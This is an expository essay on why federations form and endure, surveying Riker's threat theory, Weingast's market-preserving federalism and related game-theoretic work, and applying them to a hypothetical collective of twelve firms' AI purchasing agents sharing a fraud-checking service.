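# Why federations form and hold together, and what this implies for collectives of AI agents

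## What a federation is, and the two problems it has to solve

A federation is a union in which a common authority and its members each hold final authority over some matters, and neither can abolish the other at will. The United States, Switzerland, India and Australia are federations. The political scientist Ronald Watts, in the 2008 edition of *Comparing Federal Systems*, counted about twenty-five federations, with some 40 per cent of the world's population. In a country, the common authority, or centre, is the national government, and the members are the states, provinces or cantons. In the federal bargain, the members give up some authority to the centre in return for something only a centre can provide, such as an army big enough to deter a strong neighbour.

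An alliance is looser than a federation. Its members agree to act together but create no centre with authority over them. NATO's members, for example, work through a common organisation, but any of them can decide on its own to leave, so Watts lists it as a league. At the other extreme is a unitary state, where one central body has the final say on everything. France is an example (Da Silva 2023, *Federalism as an institutional doctrine*). Its regions have real responsibilities, but the national legislature can change or withdraw their powers, whereas the US Congress cannot abolish Texas.

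A confederation falls between an alliance and a federation. Its common government is weak: it typically depends on the members for money, faces their veto on many matters and cannot bind citizens directly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003). The thirteen American states were a confederation from 1781 until 1789, and much of the theory of federalism grew out of arguments over why it worked so badly.

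The boundaries between these categories are blurred. *Designing Federalism* (Filippov, Ordeshook and Shvetsova, 2004) points out that every government leaves local authorities some discretion and every federation has some central control. Revenue shares don't reliably distinguish federations either. In the book's figures for 1997, governments below the national level took in 52 per cent of all government revenue in Canada and 6 per cent in Belgium, and both countries are federations. The more useful test is which level of government has the final say on each matter, and whether the other level can take that authority away.

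### Why units join, and why the union lasts

Units join a federation because they expect it to bring safety from an outside enemy, a larger market, or public works that none of them could afford alone. Whether the union lasts depends on whether the centre and the members keep to its terms once it has formed, and the original reason for joining may do little to ensure that.

*The Robust Federation* (Bednar, 2008) frames the problem with the American colonies, which banded together to defend themselves against Britain. Despite this strong reason to unite, the centre they set up under the Articles of Confederation proved too weak to enforce laws, organise defence or secure trade between the states. There are many similar cases from the decades after 1945. Watts lists the West Indies (1958) and Mali (1959) among the federations founded in former colonies, and neither is among those he found still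 working half a century later. Filippov and colleagues add Czechoslovakia, which broke up although its economic and ethnic quarrels were arguably milder than those of some federations that survived.

Doubts about whether a union will last can also stop it from forming. Bednar, Eskridge and Ferejohn (1999) argue in *A Political Theory of Federalism* that rational regions will refuse to enter the deal if they see no credible way to enforce it.

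This account covers federations formed when independent units joined together, as the American states and Swiss cantons did. Other federations formed when a unitary state, such as Spain or Belgium, gave powers to its regions to calm unrest or prevent secession. The first kind is the closer model for AI agents because they already work for separate firms.

### The two dilemmas

Federations tend to drift towards either break-up or a unitary state. A federation must constantly stop the centre from overwhelming the members, which can lead to a unitary state, and stop the members from free-riding (taking the shared benefit without contributing), which can lead to break-up. *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* (de Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast, 2007) calls these the two fundamental dilemmas of federalism and holds that every federal system faces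 both.

Bednar and colleagues describe a national government tempted to enlarge its own powers and shift the cost of its programmes onto the provinces, and provinces tempted to push their costs onto their neighbours. Overreach occurs when a centre takes more authority or resources than the members granted it.

What makes the dilemmas hard is that curing one worsens the other. A case small enough for arithmetic shows why.

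### Twelve purchasing agents and a public good

A federation does not have to be made up of territories. Johannes Althusius, the early seventeenth-century writer whom many regard as the father of modern federalist thought, counted families and guilds among the units of his federations. In the last years of the Habsburg empire, Karl Renner and Otto Bauer proposed self-government for cultural minorities who lived scattered among other peoples. So the members of a federation might also be AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue goals over many steps, usually on behalf of a person or firm.

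Suppose twelve firms each own a purchasing agent, which finds suppliers, negotiates prices and places orders. The agents buy every month from the same pool of suppliers, some of whom forge invoices or ship less than they charge for. The twelve agents are an agent collective, a set of agents that deal with one another repeatedly under some common arrangement. They could each pay into a shared service that checks suppliers, detects fraud and fines cheats.

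Suppose for now that there are no fines, that the fee is $1,000 a month, and that each $1,000 the service receives prevents $3,000 of fraud. The saving is spread evenly across the twelve firms, at $250 each, because a swindler forced out of the market can't defraud any of them, including those that paid nothing. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good because it is hard to exclude people who don't pay for it.

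If all twelve pay, each gets back $3,000 for its $1,000 and comes out $2,000 ahead. If one agent stops paying, its owner keeps the $1,000 and loses only the $250 that its own fee would have brought back, so it comes out $2,750 ahead while the others drop to $1,750. Whatever the others do, paying costs each firm $1,000 and returns it only $250. If all twelve stop paying for that reason, the service closes and each of them gets nothing.

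| Firms that pay | Monthly gain of a firm that pays | Monthly gain of a firm that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | $2,000 | – |
| 11 | $1,750 | $2,750 |
| 8 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 4 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 0 | – | $0 |

This is the public goods problem. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast 1997) starts its account of why states might need a centre with a game of the same form, in which each player either contributes or shirks and all players share the proceeds equally.

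The twelve agents meet every month, though, and this repetition can sustain cooperation without a centre. Each could follow a trigger strategy, which means cooperating until a stated breach occurs and then punishing it. Here, each agent would pay until somebody fails to pay, and then never pay again. An agent that cheats under that threat gains $750 for its owner this month and loses $2,000 every month after that.

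Whether the threat works depends on how much each party values future income. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a party values the next period relative to this one. At 0.9, next month's $2,000 is worth $1,800 today, so losing that month alone outweighs the $750 gained by cheating. At 0.1, all the lost months together are worth about $220, so cheating is more profitable. A discount factor that low may seem strange for a firm, but it would fit an agent that its owner set up for one job and will switch off at the end of the month.

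Patience is only one of the conditions. De Figueiredo and Weingast find that cooperation without a centre also becomes harder as the group grows and as the benefit shrinks relative to the cost. With a hundred firms instead of twelve, each $1,000 fee would return only $30 to the firm that paid it, so the gain from skipping the fee would rise from $750 to $970. Cooperation is harder still when nobody can be certain who has paid.

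The table also shows that carrying out the threat would hurt the firms that made it. If one agent stops paying and the other eleven carry out their threat to stop too, the service closes and they get nothing. If they overlook the breach, they still make $1,750 each. In the theory the threat is still credible, because a firm that expects the rest to stop paying has no reason to go on alone. But the eleven would all do better by agreeing to let the breach pass, and the twelfth firm may well count on that. Then another stops, and the rest are again better off letting it pass, and so on until only four are paying and the service is worth nothing to them. Governments have the same problem. *The Safeguards of Federalism* (Bednar 2012) observes that retaliation between members of a federation harms them, and so it does little against minor breaches.

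### What a centre would change

Now suppose the twelve firms give the service power over them by each leaving a $10,000 deposit, from which it can take fines. If the service catches every missed payment, any fine above $750 makes paying the cheaper choice. If it catches half of them, the fine has to exceed $1,500. This solves free-riding without anyone having to threaten to end the whole arrangement, because even an agent with no interest in next month has a reason to pay.

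But the people who run the service now hold $120,000 of other firms' money and have the right to take from it. They can fine members for trivial offenses. They can also raise the fee to $2,900 and keep the difference, and each firm would still be $100 a month better off than with no service. A firm that would lose its deposit by leaving might put up with even more.

So the firms look for ways to limit the service's power, but each limit also makes it harder for the service to punish cheats. They could cap fines at $500, which would protect every member from ruin but make it profitable to stop paying. They could require all twelve to approve each fine, but then a cheat could block its own. James Madison and Alexander Hamilton made much the same complaint in the *Federalist Papers*, their case for the American constitution of 1787, where they warned that a veto for each state would make the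 central government weak and lead to delay and intrigue. De Figueiredo and Weingast give the example of national defence, where the resources that let a national government hold off foreign enemies also make it harder for the states to resist that government.

The trade-off can be less stark than in these examples. A fine of $800 with reliable detection would deter cheats and leave little room for abuse. But the firms have to set the fine without knowing how reliable detection will be or who will be running the service in five years. In a later article also titled *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, de Figueiredo (2005) follows the political scientist William Riker in saying that any solution must give the centre enough authority to provide the common goods and police the members, but not so much that it usurps everything else.

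### What it would mean to cede authority to a charter

The firms would write their choices down in a charter, which sets out what the centre may do and what the members owe. To cede authority to the centre is to give up the final decision on certain matters. A firm could no longer decide for itself whether to pay this month, whether its agent may go on buying from a supplier that the service has barred, or whether a fine against it stands. It would still decide what to buy, how much and at what price, and the service could not interfere. Neither side could change the charter alone.

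If each firm could ignore any fine it disliked and leave with its deposit intact, the twelve would have an alliance rather than a federation. If the service could change the charter by itself and dictate every purchase, the agents would be its branch offices, as in a unitary state. "The firm" is also ambiguous here, because the party that gives up authority might be the agent, its owner, or the developer, the company that trained the model the agent runs on.

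A charter also has to be enforced. Filippov and colleagues stress that constitutional clauses cannot guarantee their own enforcement, and that they become "parchment barriers" without incentives behind them. John Stuart Mill wanted an umpire independent of both levels of government to settle disputes between them, and the twelve firms could similarly hire an arbitrator. Bednar and colleagues doubt that an umpire is enough by itself. Whether a court depends on the centre or on the members, the other side will suspect it of bias.

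The firms would therefore need a self-enforcing charter, one that each party prefers to obey given what the others will do if it does not. Scholars disagree about what gives parties the incentive to accept such rules and keep obeying them. Riker held that federations begin as bargains among political leaders with military and expansionist concerns (recounted in Volden 2004, *Origin, Operation, and Significance*), which emphasizes a shared threat. On a view associated with Barry Weingast, federations last because they protect a common market, with a centre strong enough to keep trade open but too constrained to plunder it. Game theorists claim more generally that, whatever brought the parties together, a federation lasts only if its rules leave the centre and every member better off obeying than cheating.

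## The view that federations form against a shared threat

William Riker gave this view its best-known form in 1964, in *Federalism: Origin, Operation, Significance*. He asked how large territories come under one government. Conquest had been the usual way, and Riker called federalism the main alternative to empire. *Federations and the Theoretical Problem*, the opening chapter of *Designing Federalism*, begins with that remark. A politician who wants more territory but lacks the strength or the will to seize it has to offer the people who already run it a federation, in which the new central government takes over defence above all.

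### The bargain and its two conditions

In Riker's account, politicians make the federal bargain, and he assumed they do so rationally. One group proposes the union and another accepts it.

The expansion condition, as quoted in Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook's *Alliances Versus Federations* (1994), is that the politicians who make the offer want to "expand their territorial control", usually to meet a military or diplomatic threat from outside or to prepare for aggression and aggrandizement of their own. They also want to expand peacefully, since a ruler who could annex his neighbours would have no reason to make them concessions.

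The military condition concerns the politicians who accept. They give up some independence because they want protection from a threat or a share in whatever the larger state may win, and they must want this more than they want to stay independent.

The American founding fits both conditions fairly well. Edmund Randolph of Virginia opened the main business of the constitutional convention on 29 May 1787 by listing five defects in the Articles of Confederation, the first of which was the lack of security against foreign invasion. But he also complained that the states were missing out on customs duties and the promotion of commerce, so the same speech could support an economic theory of why federations form.

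Riker restated his argument in 1975, in a chapter for the *Handbook of Political Science*. Wikisum's *Riker*, a set of unsigned graduate-student notes on that chapter, quotes its main claims with page numbers, though the scholar who hosts the notes does not vouch for their accuracy. Riker listed four features that he found in every federation founded since 1787. Two were the motives just described. The others were a successful federation to imitate, namely the United States, and some earlier association between the units, such as membership of the same empire. He dropped these two as requirements because the Americans had federated without a successful model to copy, and nobody had given a logical reason why an earlier association should be needed.

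In the restatement, Riker also widened the list of dangers, writing that every successfully formed federation must have faced "a significant external or internal threat or a significant opportunity for aggression". He added that only a bigger government could have dealt with the threat or carried out the aggression. Members joined to gain size, which he thought was an advantage until a state grew too big to defend itself or collect its taxes. He also predicted that a federation would break up only if no significant threat remained, and would become a unitary state only if people's loyalty to their provinces was fairly weak.

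### Did Riker show that a threat is necessary?

Riker claimed that a threat or an opportunity for aggression is necessary for a federation to form, not that it is sufficient. His claim is therefore consistent with the case of NATO, whose founders shared a formidable enemy in the Soviet Union but formed an alliance instead of a federation, though the case shows how much the claim leaves unexplained. A single exception would refute the 1975 version of the claim, but the Center for the Study of Federalism's encyclopedia entry on Riker describes a weaker thesis about how "most" federal systems began, which allows for a few exceptions.

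The claim that federations need a threat to form can be refuted only by finding one that formed without a threat. Riker examined a number of federations and generally found a threat in each. The Wikisum notes object that he should also have looked at every place where his conditions held and checked whether a federation followed. That would test whether the conditions are sufficient, not whether they are necessary, but the objection does point to a real weakness, which is that threats are common. If almost every cluster of small states has had an enemy or a dangerous quarrel at some time, then finding a threat at each founding shows very little, because the neighbours that stayed separate had threats too. A more useful test would compare threatened and unthreatened groups of states to see whether the threatened ones federate more often.

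Riker thought that politicians in the British Caribbean, and those who tried to bring Singapore into Malaysia, would have saved themselves much wasted effort if they had noticed that his conditions were missing. Yet the West Indies did federate in 1958, and Singapore did join Malaysia in 1963, though both unions soon broke up. Riker's claim avoids these most obvious counterexamples only if the word "successfully" excludes unions that form without a threat and then collapse. Read that way, it is a claim about which federations last.

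Scholars face a similar difficulty in deciding what counts as a federation. Riker thought that a strong ruling party could make the division of powers "quite meaningless", and gave as examples the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Mexico under its long-governing party, the PRI. Modern history has only a few dozen federations, so whether a universal claim holds can depend on how a scholar classifies two or three of them.

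Riker also predicted that the European Economic Community would not become a federal union unless a significant threat appeared, and he mocked the hope that economic problems could bring federations about as "perverse idealism". The Wikisum notes call the forecast "flat wrong", because European integration went furthest after the Soviet Union had gone. That is too harsh, since members of the European Union can leave it, as Britain did in 2020, and by the usual definitions it still falls short of a federation. But many of its members have handed control of their currency to a central bank without an army threatening their borders, which is hard to explain with a theory that allows only military motives.

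### Nigeria, and what survives of the theory

Riker counted the Nigerian federation of 1954 among his cases and identified the outside threat as the expansionist ambition of Ghana and its leader, Kwame Nkrumah. Babalola (2013), in *The origins of Nigerian federalism*, argues that the theory is inadequate here and points to the mixture of forces that pulled Nigeria's peoples together and pushed them apart. The dates support Babalola's criticism, since in 1954 both Nigeria and Ghana, then called the Gold Coast, were still British colonies. Ghana was also by far the smaller of the two. Riker's defenders could reply that Nigerian politicians were thinking ahead to independence, but they would need evidence that those politicians were worried about Ghana.

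Scholars of Nigeria point to more domestic causes. Elaigwu, in *The Federal Republic of Nigeria*, argues that the country's size and diverse communities made federal compromise attractive and politically imperative. Apart from a few months in 1966, Nigeria has kept some form of federalism since independence, even under generals who called their regime the "Federal Military Government". Babalola (2015), in *The efficacy of federalism in a multi-ethnic state*, likewise describes the founders as holding together diverse ethnic groups. On this reading, Nigeria belongs with Spain and Belgium and doesn't fit well with Riker's account of separate units striking a bargain.

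Riker could defend his theory with his 1975 wording, since the danger of ethnic conflict or secession could count as an internal threat. But this defense makes the theory hard to disprove. Politicians rarely rewrite a constitution unless something is going badly wrong, so a critic would struggle to name a founding that no internal threat preceded.

Mikhail Filippov, who co-wrote *Designing Federalism*, thinks the argument over military threats has distracted people from what was valuable in Riker's work, because scholars who reject the claim about threats also dismiss his general theory. For Filippov, the innovation was to explain a constitution by the choices of individual people. This approach is called methodological individualism, and he credits Riker as the first to apply it to institutions and constitutions. Earlier writers could say that a nation federated because its society was diverse.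 Under Riker's approach, a scholar has to ask who proposed the union, who accepted it and what each of them expected to gain. These are good questions to ask about Nigeria, whatever one thinks of the case of Ghana. Filippov sees the theory of federalism as part of Riker's wider theory of democratic institutions, and he draws lessons from it for people designing federations now.

This is a fair defence of the method, and Volden also credits Riker with bringing a more scientific approach to the field. But the idea that politicians federate when they expect to gain rules out almost nothing unless we specify the gains. Riker's insistence on military gains made his theory easy to attack but also testable.

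### Why federate rather than ally?

Even if Riker was right that threatened states want to pool their strength, they could do so by treaty and keep their independence. Niou and Ordeshook noticed that his theory didn't explain why states would go further and federate, and they tried to explain it with the model in *Alliances Versus Federations*.

Each state in the model starts with some economic and military resources. States value only the economic resources for their own sake. Arms matter because they let a state resist threats, and Niou and Ordeshook later let states use arms to make threats as well. A state that feels unsafe can turn economic resources into arms, but it would like others to bear that cost. Over several stages, the states decide how much to arm and whom to combine with.

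An alliance holds only as long as each ally prefers to keep its word. Allies worry that a partner may fail to show up to fight, or may feel so safe behind the alliance that it starts a war and draws the others in. A federation serves the same military purpose but has a "higher authority", set up at the founding, that can make members do their part.

Niou and Ordeshook then compare all the ways the states could divide themselves into alliances. A division is stable if no state gains by breaking away from it. In their model, states federate if and only if two conditions hold. First, either no stable division exists, or one exists but the states would do better under another division that would not hold together by itself. Second, each state's gain from federating, measured against its security value, must make up for its loss of sovereignty. A state's security value is the most it can guarantee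 itself whatever the others do.

In an invented example, two states border a hostile empire. Each has wealth of 100 and can spend 30 of it on arms. If both arm, the empire leaves them alone and each keeps 70. If only one arms, it does all the fighting and ends up with 30, while the other buys the empire off cheaply and keeps 80. If neither arms, both pay heavy tribute and each keeps 45.

| What a state keeps | If its neighbour arms | If its neighbour does not |
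|---|---|---|
| It arms | 70 | 30 |
| It does not arm | 80 | 45 |

Each state is better off unarmed whatever its neighbour does. A treaty in which both promise to arm would give each a payoff of 70, but either could gain another 10 by breaking it. The only stable outcome is that neither arms and each gets 45, which is also its security value, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. Both states therefore gain from a centre that can tax them and raise the army for them, provided each values its lost sovereignty at less than 25, the difference between the two payoffs.

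If the empire is dangerous enough to come back for the unarmed state once it has finished with the armed one, a state that stands aside while its neighbour fights is left with, say, 40. Keeping the treaty is worth 70, so both states keep it voluntarily and don't need a federation. In this case, a greater threat makes federation less likely. In the model, federation depends on whether the threat makes allies reliable, not directly on how large the threat is. A common enemy sometimes makes allies reliable even when they detest each other, and Niou (2019) gives Churchill's alliance with Stalin against Hitler as an example.

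The model is hard to test, because nobody can observe the treaties that states would have broken or measure sovereignty. It is mainly useful for showing what evidence a historian needs to explain a federation by a threat, which is evidence that an alliance was failing or would have failed. The American states could plausibly argue this in 1787, after some years of a weak confederation.

In *Federations*, reviewed by Fenna (2012), Chad Rector gives a different answer to the same puzzle. He argues that some states would be more exposed than others in a looser organisation, because once they depended on their partners, the partners could press them for better terms. These vulnerable states therefore hold out for a federal constitution, which gives them some control over the stronger ones. Rector thus traces the need for a centre to a few states' greater fear of being cheated, whereas Niou and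 Ordeshook trace it to every state's temptation to cheat.

### Germany and Italy

In both accounts, states are free to refuse to join. Many of the states absorbed into Germany and Italy in the nineteenth century had much less choice. The kingdom of Prussia united Germany and the kingdom of Piedmont united Italy, both through a mixture of war and negotiation. Prussia's income per head was on average 1.9 times that of the states it absorbed, and Piedmont's was 1.7 times. Yet Italy became a unitary state in 1861, while Germany became a federation in 1871.

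*Rethinking The Origins of Federalism* (Ziblatt, 2004) compares Germany and Italy to examine what Ziblatt calls a paradox. A core state must be unyielding enough to forge a union but accommodating enough to leave its members some authority. Prussia was stronger relative to the future Germany than Piedmont was relative to the future Italy. Yet after defeating Austria and several German states in 1866, Prussia granted the federal concessions that Piedmont did not. This conflicts with Riker's reasoning, which suggests that a core makes such concessions when it is too weak to avoid them.

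A shortage of federal ideas in Italy doesn't explain the difference either. The priest Vincenzo Gioberti wanted a confederation of princes under the pope, Carlo Cattaneo led a liberal school of federalists, and the south had regional autonomists. Count Cavour, Piedmont's prime minister, repeatedly tried to negotiate with other Italian governments, including Florence's.

Ziblatt argues that Cavour had few capable governments to bargain with. The smaller states of Germany and Italy differed in infrastructural capacity, which Ziblatt measures by how well they could tax, conscript soldiers and keep control of their territory. Most of the German states had constitutions, parliaments and working bureaucracies, so Prussia could leave them in place and still get revenue, troops and order from them. After 1871 Germany's central government passed most of the important laws and the states' own officials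 carried them out. The Italian states were mostly patrimonial, meaning that their rulers ran them rather like private estates. They governed badly, and in 1860 Sicily and Naples were falling into disorder. Leaving these governments in charge would have given the new kingdom few of the benefits of union, so Piedmont absorbed them and ruled directly. Ziblatt finds that wealth is only weakly related to his three measures in Italy, so differences in capacity don't seem to be just differences in wealth.

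Ziblatt also looked at seventeen European states when they adopted their first modern national constitutions. Three became federations: Switzerland in 1848, Germany in 1871 and Austria in 1920. In all three, the regions already had their own parliaments, constitutions and administrations. Of the fourteen that became unitary, only Denmark, in 1849, had modern parliaments below the national level. The pattern is striking, but it rests on three federations, and Ziblatt has to add another factor, the absence of federal ideas, to explain Denmark. The pattern also fits another explanation: a region with a working parliament may keep its powers because it is better able to resist the centre, whether or not the centre finds it useful.

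Some details of German unification are still compatible with Riker's view. Prussia annexed Hanover, joining its own eastern and western provinces, but left Saxony intact, as France and Austria both insisted. Outside powers thus helped decide which members the federation had by protecting a small state from Prussia. A core state may want its neighbours because of threats, but what it does with them once it has them may depend on capacity.

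### When those who must pay can leave

A central government needs money to fight wars, and people are reluctant to provide it. Riker's view suggests that an outside threat makes the money easier to raise, because the ruler needs it badly enough to offer those who pay some control over how he spends it, and they fear for their property enough to agree. Many historians have explained Europe's medieval parliaments similarly. But political scientists who modelled this exchange as a game between a ruler and a wealthy elite found that a strong threat can make the exchange fail.

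In the game, the ruler first decides whether to accept a parliament. A parliament gives the elite a larger share of the country's wealth and makes it more likely that taxes are spent on defence. The ruler then asks for a tax, and the elite pays or doesn't. A ruler who has the money and isn't bound by a parliament can spend it on the army or keep it. Finally, the enemy attacks and either wins or loses.

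In this example, with numbers that are again invented, the ruler has wealth of 25, the elite has 100, and the tax is 20. Against a weak enemy, the country has an 80 per cent chance of surviving if the ruler buys an army and a 50 per cent chance if he doesn't. Against a strong enemy, the chances are 50 and 20 per cent. An unbound ruler facing the weak enemy does better by pocketing the tax, because a 50 per cent chance of keeping 45 is worth 22.5 and an 80 per cent chance of keeping 25 is worth 20. Facing the strong enemy, even a selfish ruler buys the army, because a 50 per cent chance of keeping 25 is worth 12.5 and a 20 per cent chance of keeping 45 is worth 9.

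Some elites own land, which they cannot move, while others are merchants, who can ship or hide their wealth at some cost. Suppose a merchant who leaves saves 60 out of 100. The table shows what each choice is worth on average if a parliament is certain to bind the ruler.

| Choice | Weak enemy | Strong enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner or merchant pays a ruler bound by a parliament | 64 | 40 |
| Landowner pays an unbound ruler | 40 | 40 |
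| Landowner refuses to pay | 50 | 20 |
| Merchant leaves | 60 | 60 |

A strong enemy ends the deal in which the landowner or the merchant pays the ruler in return for a parliament. When the enemy is weak, the landowner will pay a ruler who accepts a parliament and refuse one who doesn't, so the ruler has a reason to accept. When the enemy is strong, the landowner pays either way, because refusing is worth only 20 to him. The ruler knows this and has no reason to accept any limits. The merchant will also pay a ruler bound by a parliament when the enemy is weak. When the enemy is strong, he leaves with or without a parliament, because even a funded army gives the country only an even chance of survival, and leaving saves him 60 for certain.

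A very weak threat doesn't produce a parliament either, since the ruler won't give up wealth and freedom for an army he hardly needs. Power-sharing is therefore most likely at some intermediate level of threat. Within that range, a slightly stronger enemy may make it more or less likely, depending on factors such as the cost of war and how firmly a parliament can bind the ruler.

There are historical cases of each breakdown. French landowners faced a serious danger of invasion and could not credibly refuse the crown. In parts of Germany, princes could offer merchants only weak protection on long trade routes, and the merchants, who had ships and the skill to use them, formed their own leagues, such as the Hanseatic League. England's position made invasion less likely, which helps to explain why its parliament outlived most of the others. The modellers chose these cases to illustrate the logic,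 and there are too few to prove it. The cases also concern a ruler and his subjects, whereas the members of a federation are governments. But a province deciding whether to pay for a common army has to make the same calculation, and it matters a great deal whether the province could go elsewhere.

### What the view predicts for agent collectives

On this view, the twelve firms with purchasing agents will set up a central authority if they face a danger that none of them can handle alone, such as an organised ring of invoice forgers, and if each firm would gain by leaving the defence to the others. If the ring is so dangerous that every firm does its share unprompted, an alliance is enough. Experiments that set groups of AI agents against a rival, and the joint steps that AI companies have already taken, therefore support the threat view only where a looser arrangement would have failed. Owners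 who can move their agents to another pool of suppliers within a day are like the merchant, and in a severe wave of fraud they will probably leave before they agree on a charter. Owners tied to the pool by long contracts are more like the landowner, and may sign a charter that puts no limits on the centre. If Ziblatt's finding applies here, a centre more powerful than the firms will leave decisions to those whose own fraud checks work and take over purchasing for the rest. If Riker was right about why federations dissolve, the firms will start to leave only once the forgers have gone.

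## The view that federations last because they protect a market

No neighbour has threatened to invade Switzerland for decades, yet its cantons show no sign of separating. Riker's theory does little to explain this, because it holds that a threat is what makes union worthwhile. Barry Weingast, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued that a well-designed federation lets people trade over a large area without much fear that any government will plunder them. That would make the union worth keeping even when it has no enemies.

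### A government strong enough to protect can also take

Businesses need a government that can enforce contracts and stop theft. But a government with that much power can also confiscate their wealth, tax it heavily or print money until their savings are worth little. *Federalism, Chinese Style* (Montinola, Qian and Weingast, 1996) describes this as the fundamental dilemma of any government that wants to build markets.

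Suppose a factory costs 100 to build and will earn 150 over its life. Before it is built, the government will promise to take only 20 in tax, which would leave the owner 30 ahead. Once the factory stands, the owner can't get the 100 back, and the government can demand 140. The owner will keep running the factory, because 10 is better than nothing. Anyone who foresees this won't build, and then the government gets no tax. Both sides lose because the government can't bind itself to its promise.

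A government might keep its promise to protect its reputation with future investors. Montinola and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because money may run short or new leaders may take over who never made the promise. In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, Weingast (1995) looked instead for political institutions that would make the promise believable, and found them in one kind of federation, which he called market-preserving federalism.

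### Five conditions

Weingast set five conditions for a federation of this kind. Later restatements put them in a different order.

The first is the division of authority between two levels of government, which defines a federation and keeps the two from competing for the same things. In Russia, according to a Hoover Institution article on its federal system, the centre and the regions often competed for the same taxes, and the total tax burden became too heavy for the economy.

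The members have the main say over their own economies. If the centre made all the rules, a bad rule would apply everywhere, and a business could not escape it by moving within the country. Weingast (2007), in *Second Generation Fiscal Federalism*, gives India from independence until the mid-1990s as an example of a federation whose centre left the states too little authority.

The centre polices a common market, in which goods, money and workers can move freely between members. Without a common market, a province has the same power over its businesses as a national government. In 1985 the Chinese province of Jiangxi stopped controlling the price of pigs, and its farmers began selling to richer neighbouring provinces. The provincial government was spending heavily to keep pork cheap in its cities, so it set up tax offices on the border. Whichever authority collected the tax could keep it,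 so many counties and townships opened tax offices too, and pig production fell sharply.

Every government must also face a hard budget constraint, which means covering its spending from its own revenue and limited borrowing. The constraint is soft if the government can count on somebody else to cover a shortfall. Businesses can then still leave a badly run province, but its officials have little reason to mind, because someone will make up the lost taxes.

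Finally, neither the centre nor the members can change this division of powers alone. Otherwise, the other conditions would last only as long as the centre tolerated them. A province might promise investors low taxes and fair courts, but they would have to consider whether the centre would let it keep that promise. Weingast's original version required the division to be self-enforcing. *Market Preserving Federalism in the USA* (2024), an admiring post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, says he gives little detail about how that happens.

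The conditions work only together. Montinola and colleagues judge that the Soviet Union met just the condition about levels of government, because its lower governments administered the centre's decisions and had little power of their own.

### Two promises, and how competition helps to keep them

Qian and Weingast (1997), in *Federalism as a Commitment to Reserving Market Incentives*, reduce the theory to two promises that a state has to make believable: that it won't take the gains of those who succeed, and that it won't bail out those who fail. Managers who expect a rescue have little reason to plan carefully.

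Competition between members supports the first promise fairly directly. A province that seizes a factory scares off investors who might have built another, and in a common market they can easily build in a neighboring province instead. But existing factories can't move, so competition doesn't protect them from a province that expects no new investors.

Competition between provinces for firms can also discourage bailouts, as Qian and Roland (1996) modelled in *Federalism and the Soft Budget Constraint*. In their model, a government deciding whether to rescue a failing project weighs the political benefit against the economic cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a province owns a failing steelworks. Closing it would lose the officials political support they value at 10, and rescuing it would take 8 of public money. If that money would otherwise buy roads worth 8 to local people, the officials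 rescue the steelworks. But if better roads would also attract outside firms that pay 4 in taxes, the roads are worth 12, and the officials let the steelworks close. The provinces may gain little overall, since they mostly draw firms from one another, but each still has a reason to refuse the rescue.

This mechanism restrains the members much more than the centre. Montinola and colleagues point out that a country has many provincial governments, but its national government has no rival inside the country. The theory therefore also requires that the centre be limited to a few tasks, such as policing the common market and managing the currency, and that these limits be hard to change. Qian and Roland add that central control of money, combined with local control of spending, may harden budget constraints, because provinces can't print money to cover their spending.

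### England and the United States

Weingast writes that the richest country in the world has almost always been a federation over the last three centuries, first the Dutch Republic, then England, then the United States. Three countries are a small sample, and England is a doubtful case. Weingast calls it federal in practice, though not in law, from about 1700 until the middle of the nineteenth century. Local magistrates could largely choose whether to enforce old rules on wages and apprenticeship, and new industries could grow where nobody enforced them. But Parliament could overrule any magistrate. In 1721 it banned most printed cotton cloth nationwide to please the wool and silk trades, and the ban lasted more than fifty years. England had a common market and a good deal of local regulation, but Parliament could change any division of powers.

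The United States fits this view better. The constitution of 1787 answered complaints about trade barriers between the states by giving Congress power over interstate trade, while leaving most economic regulation to the states. State legislatures also chose the senators until 1913, which, as Economist Writing Every Day notes, gave the states more power over national policy.

However, the market that these limits preserved included a trade in enslaved people, and the southern states used their influence to stop the centre from interfering with it. In 1860 and 1861 eleven of them left the union, giving up a large common market to protect slavery. Weingast's defenders can reply that the southern states no longer trusted the division of powers to last. Even so, the case shows that a profitable market won't hold a federation together when some members think the centre threatens something they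 value more.

Most of the evidence for this view concerns growth rather than survival. Montinola and colleagues list Argentina, Brazil and India as federations that fail at least two of the conditions. Yet all three are still federations, India since 1950 and the others, with interruptions, since the nineteenth century. So the conditions can't be necessary for survival. They may explain how much the members gain from staying, and therefore how much it would take to make them leave.

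### China

China's economy grew by about 9 per cent a year in the fifteen years after its reforms began in 1979, without democracy, independent courts or secure private property. Montinola and colleagues explain this by the relations between its governments. By 1985 enterprises under the central government produced only 20 per cent of state-owned industry's output. From 1980, provinces signed contracts that fixed for several years how much revenue they would hand over. Under the contracts in force between 1988 and 1993, nineteen of thirty-five provinces and cities kept every extra yuan of the revenue they covered, so their officials had an obvious reason to want local businesses to do well.

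Township and village governments owned firms, as higher governments did, but unlike higher governments they couldn't set up trade barriers or borrow freely from the state banks. In 1989 about three million township and village enterprises went bankrupt or were taken over by other such enterprises, while the state bailed out almost all loss-making state firms. Township and village firms had no more than 8 per cent of outstanding loans that year but made more than a quarter of industrial output, a share that rose to 30 per cent by the end of 1993. Since governments owned both kinds of firm, ownership alone can't explain the difference. But the township firms were also newer, smaller and able to hire cheap rural labour, so hard budgets may not fully explain it either.

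The common market was the weakest part of the Chinese system. Almost every province had its own car factory, and in 1992 the country's assembly plants, of which there were at least 126, made an average of about 10,000 vehicles each. That was too few to be efficient, and the plants survived behind provincial trade barriers. Competition weakened some of these barriers. Binzhou, in Hunan province, started out much like Shaoguan, across the border in Guangdong. When Guangdong reformed first and goods began to flow there, Binzhou set up tax offices on the border to stop them. Years later, people in Binzhou pressed for reform because they could see that their neighbours were doing better. The central government allowed some reform in 1988. Binzhou closed the border offices and soon collected far more tax from ordinary business than the offices had ever brought in.

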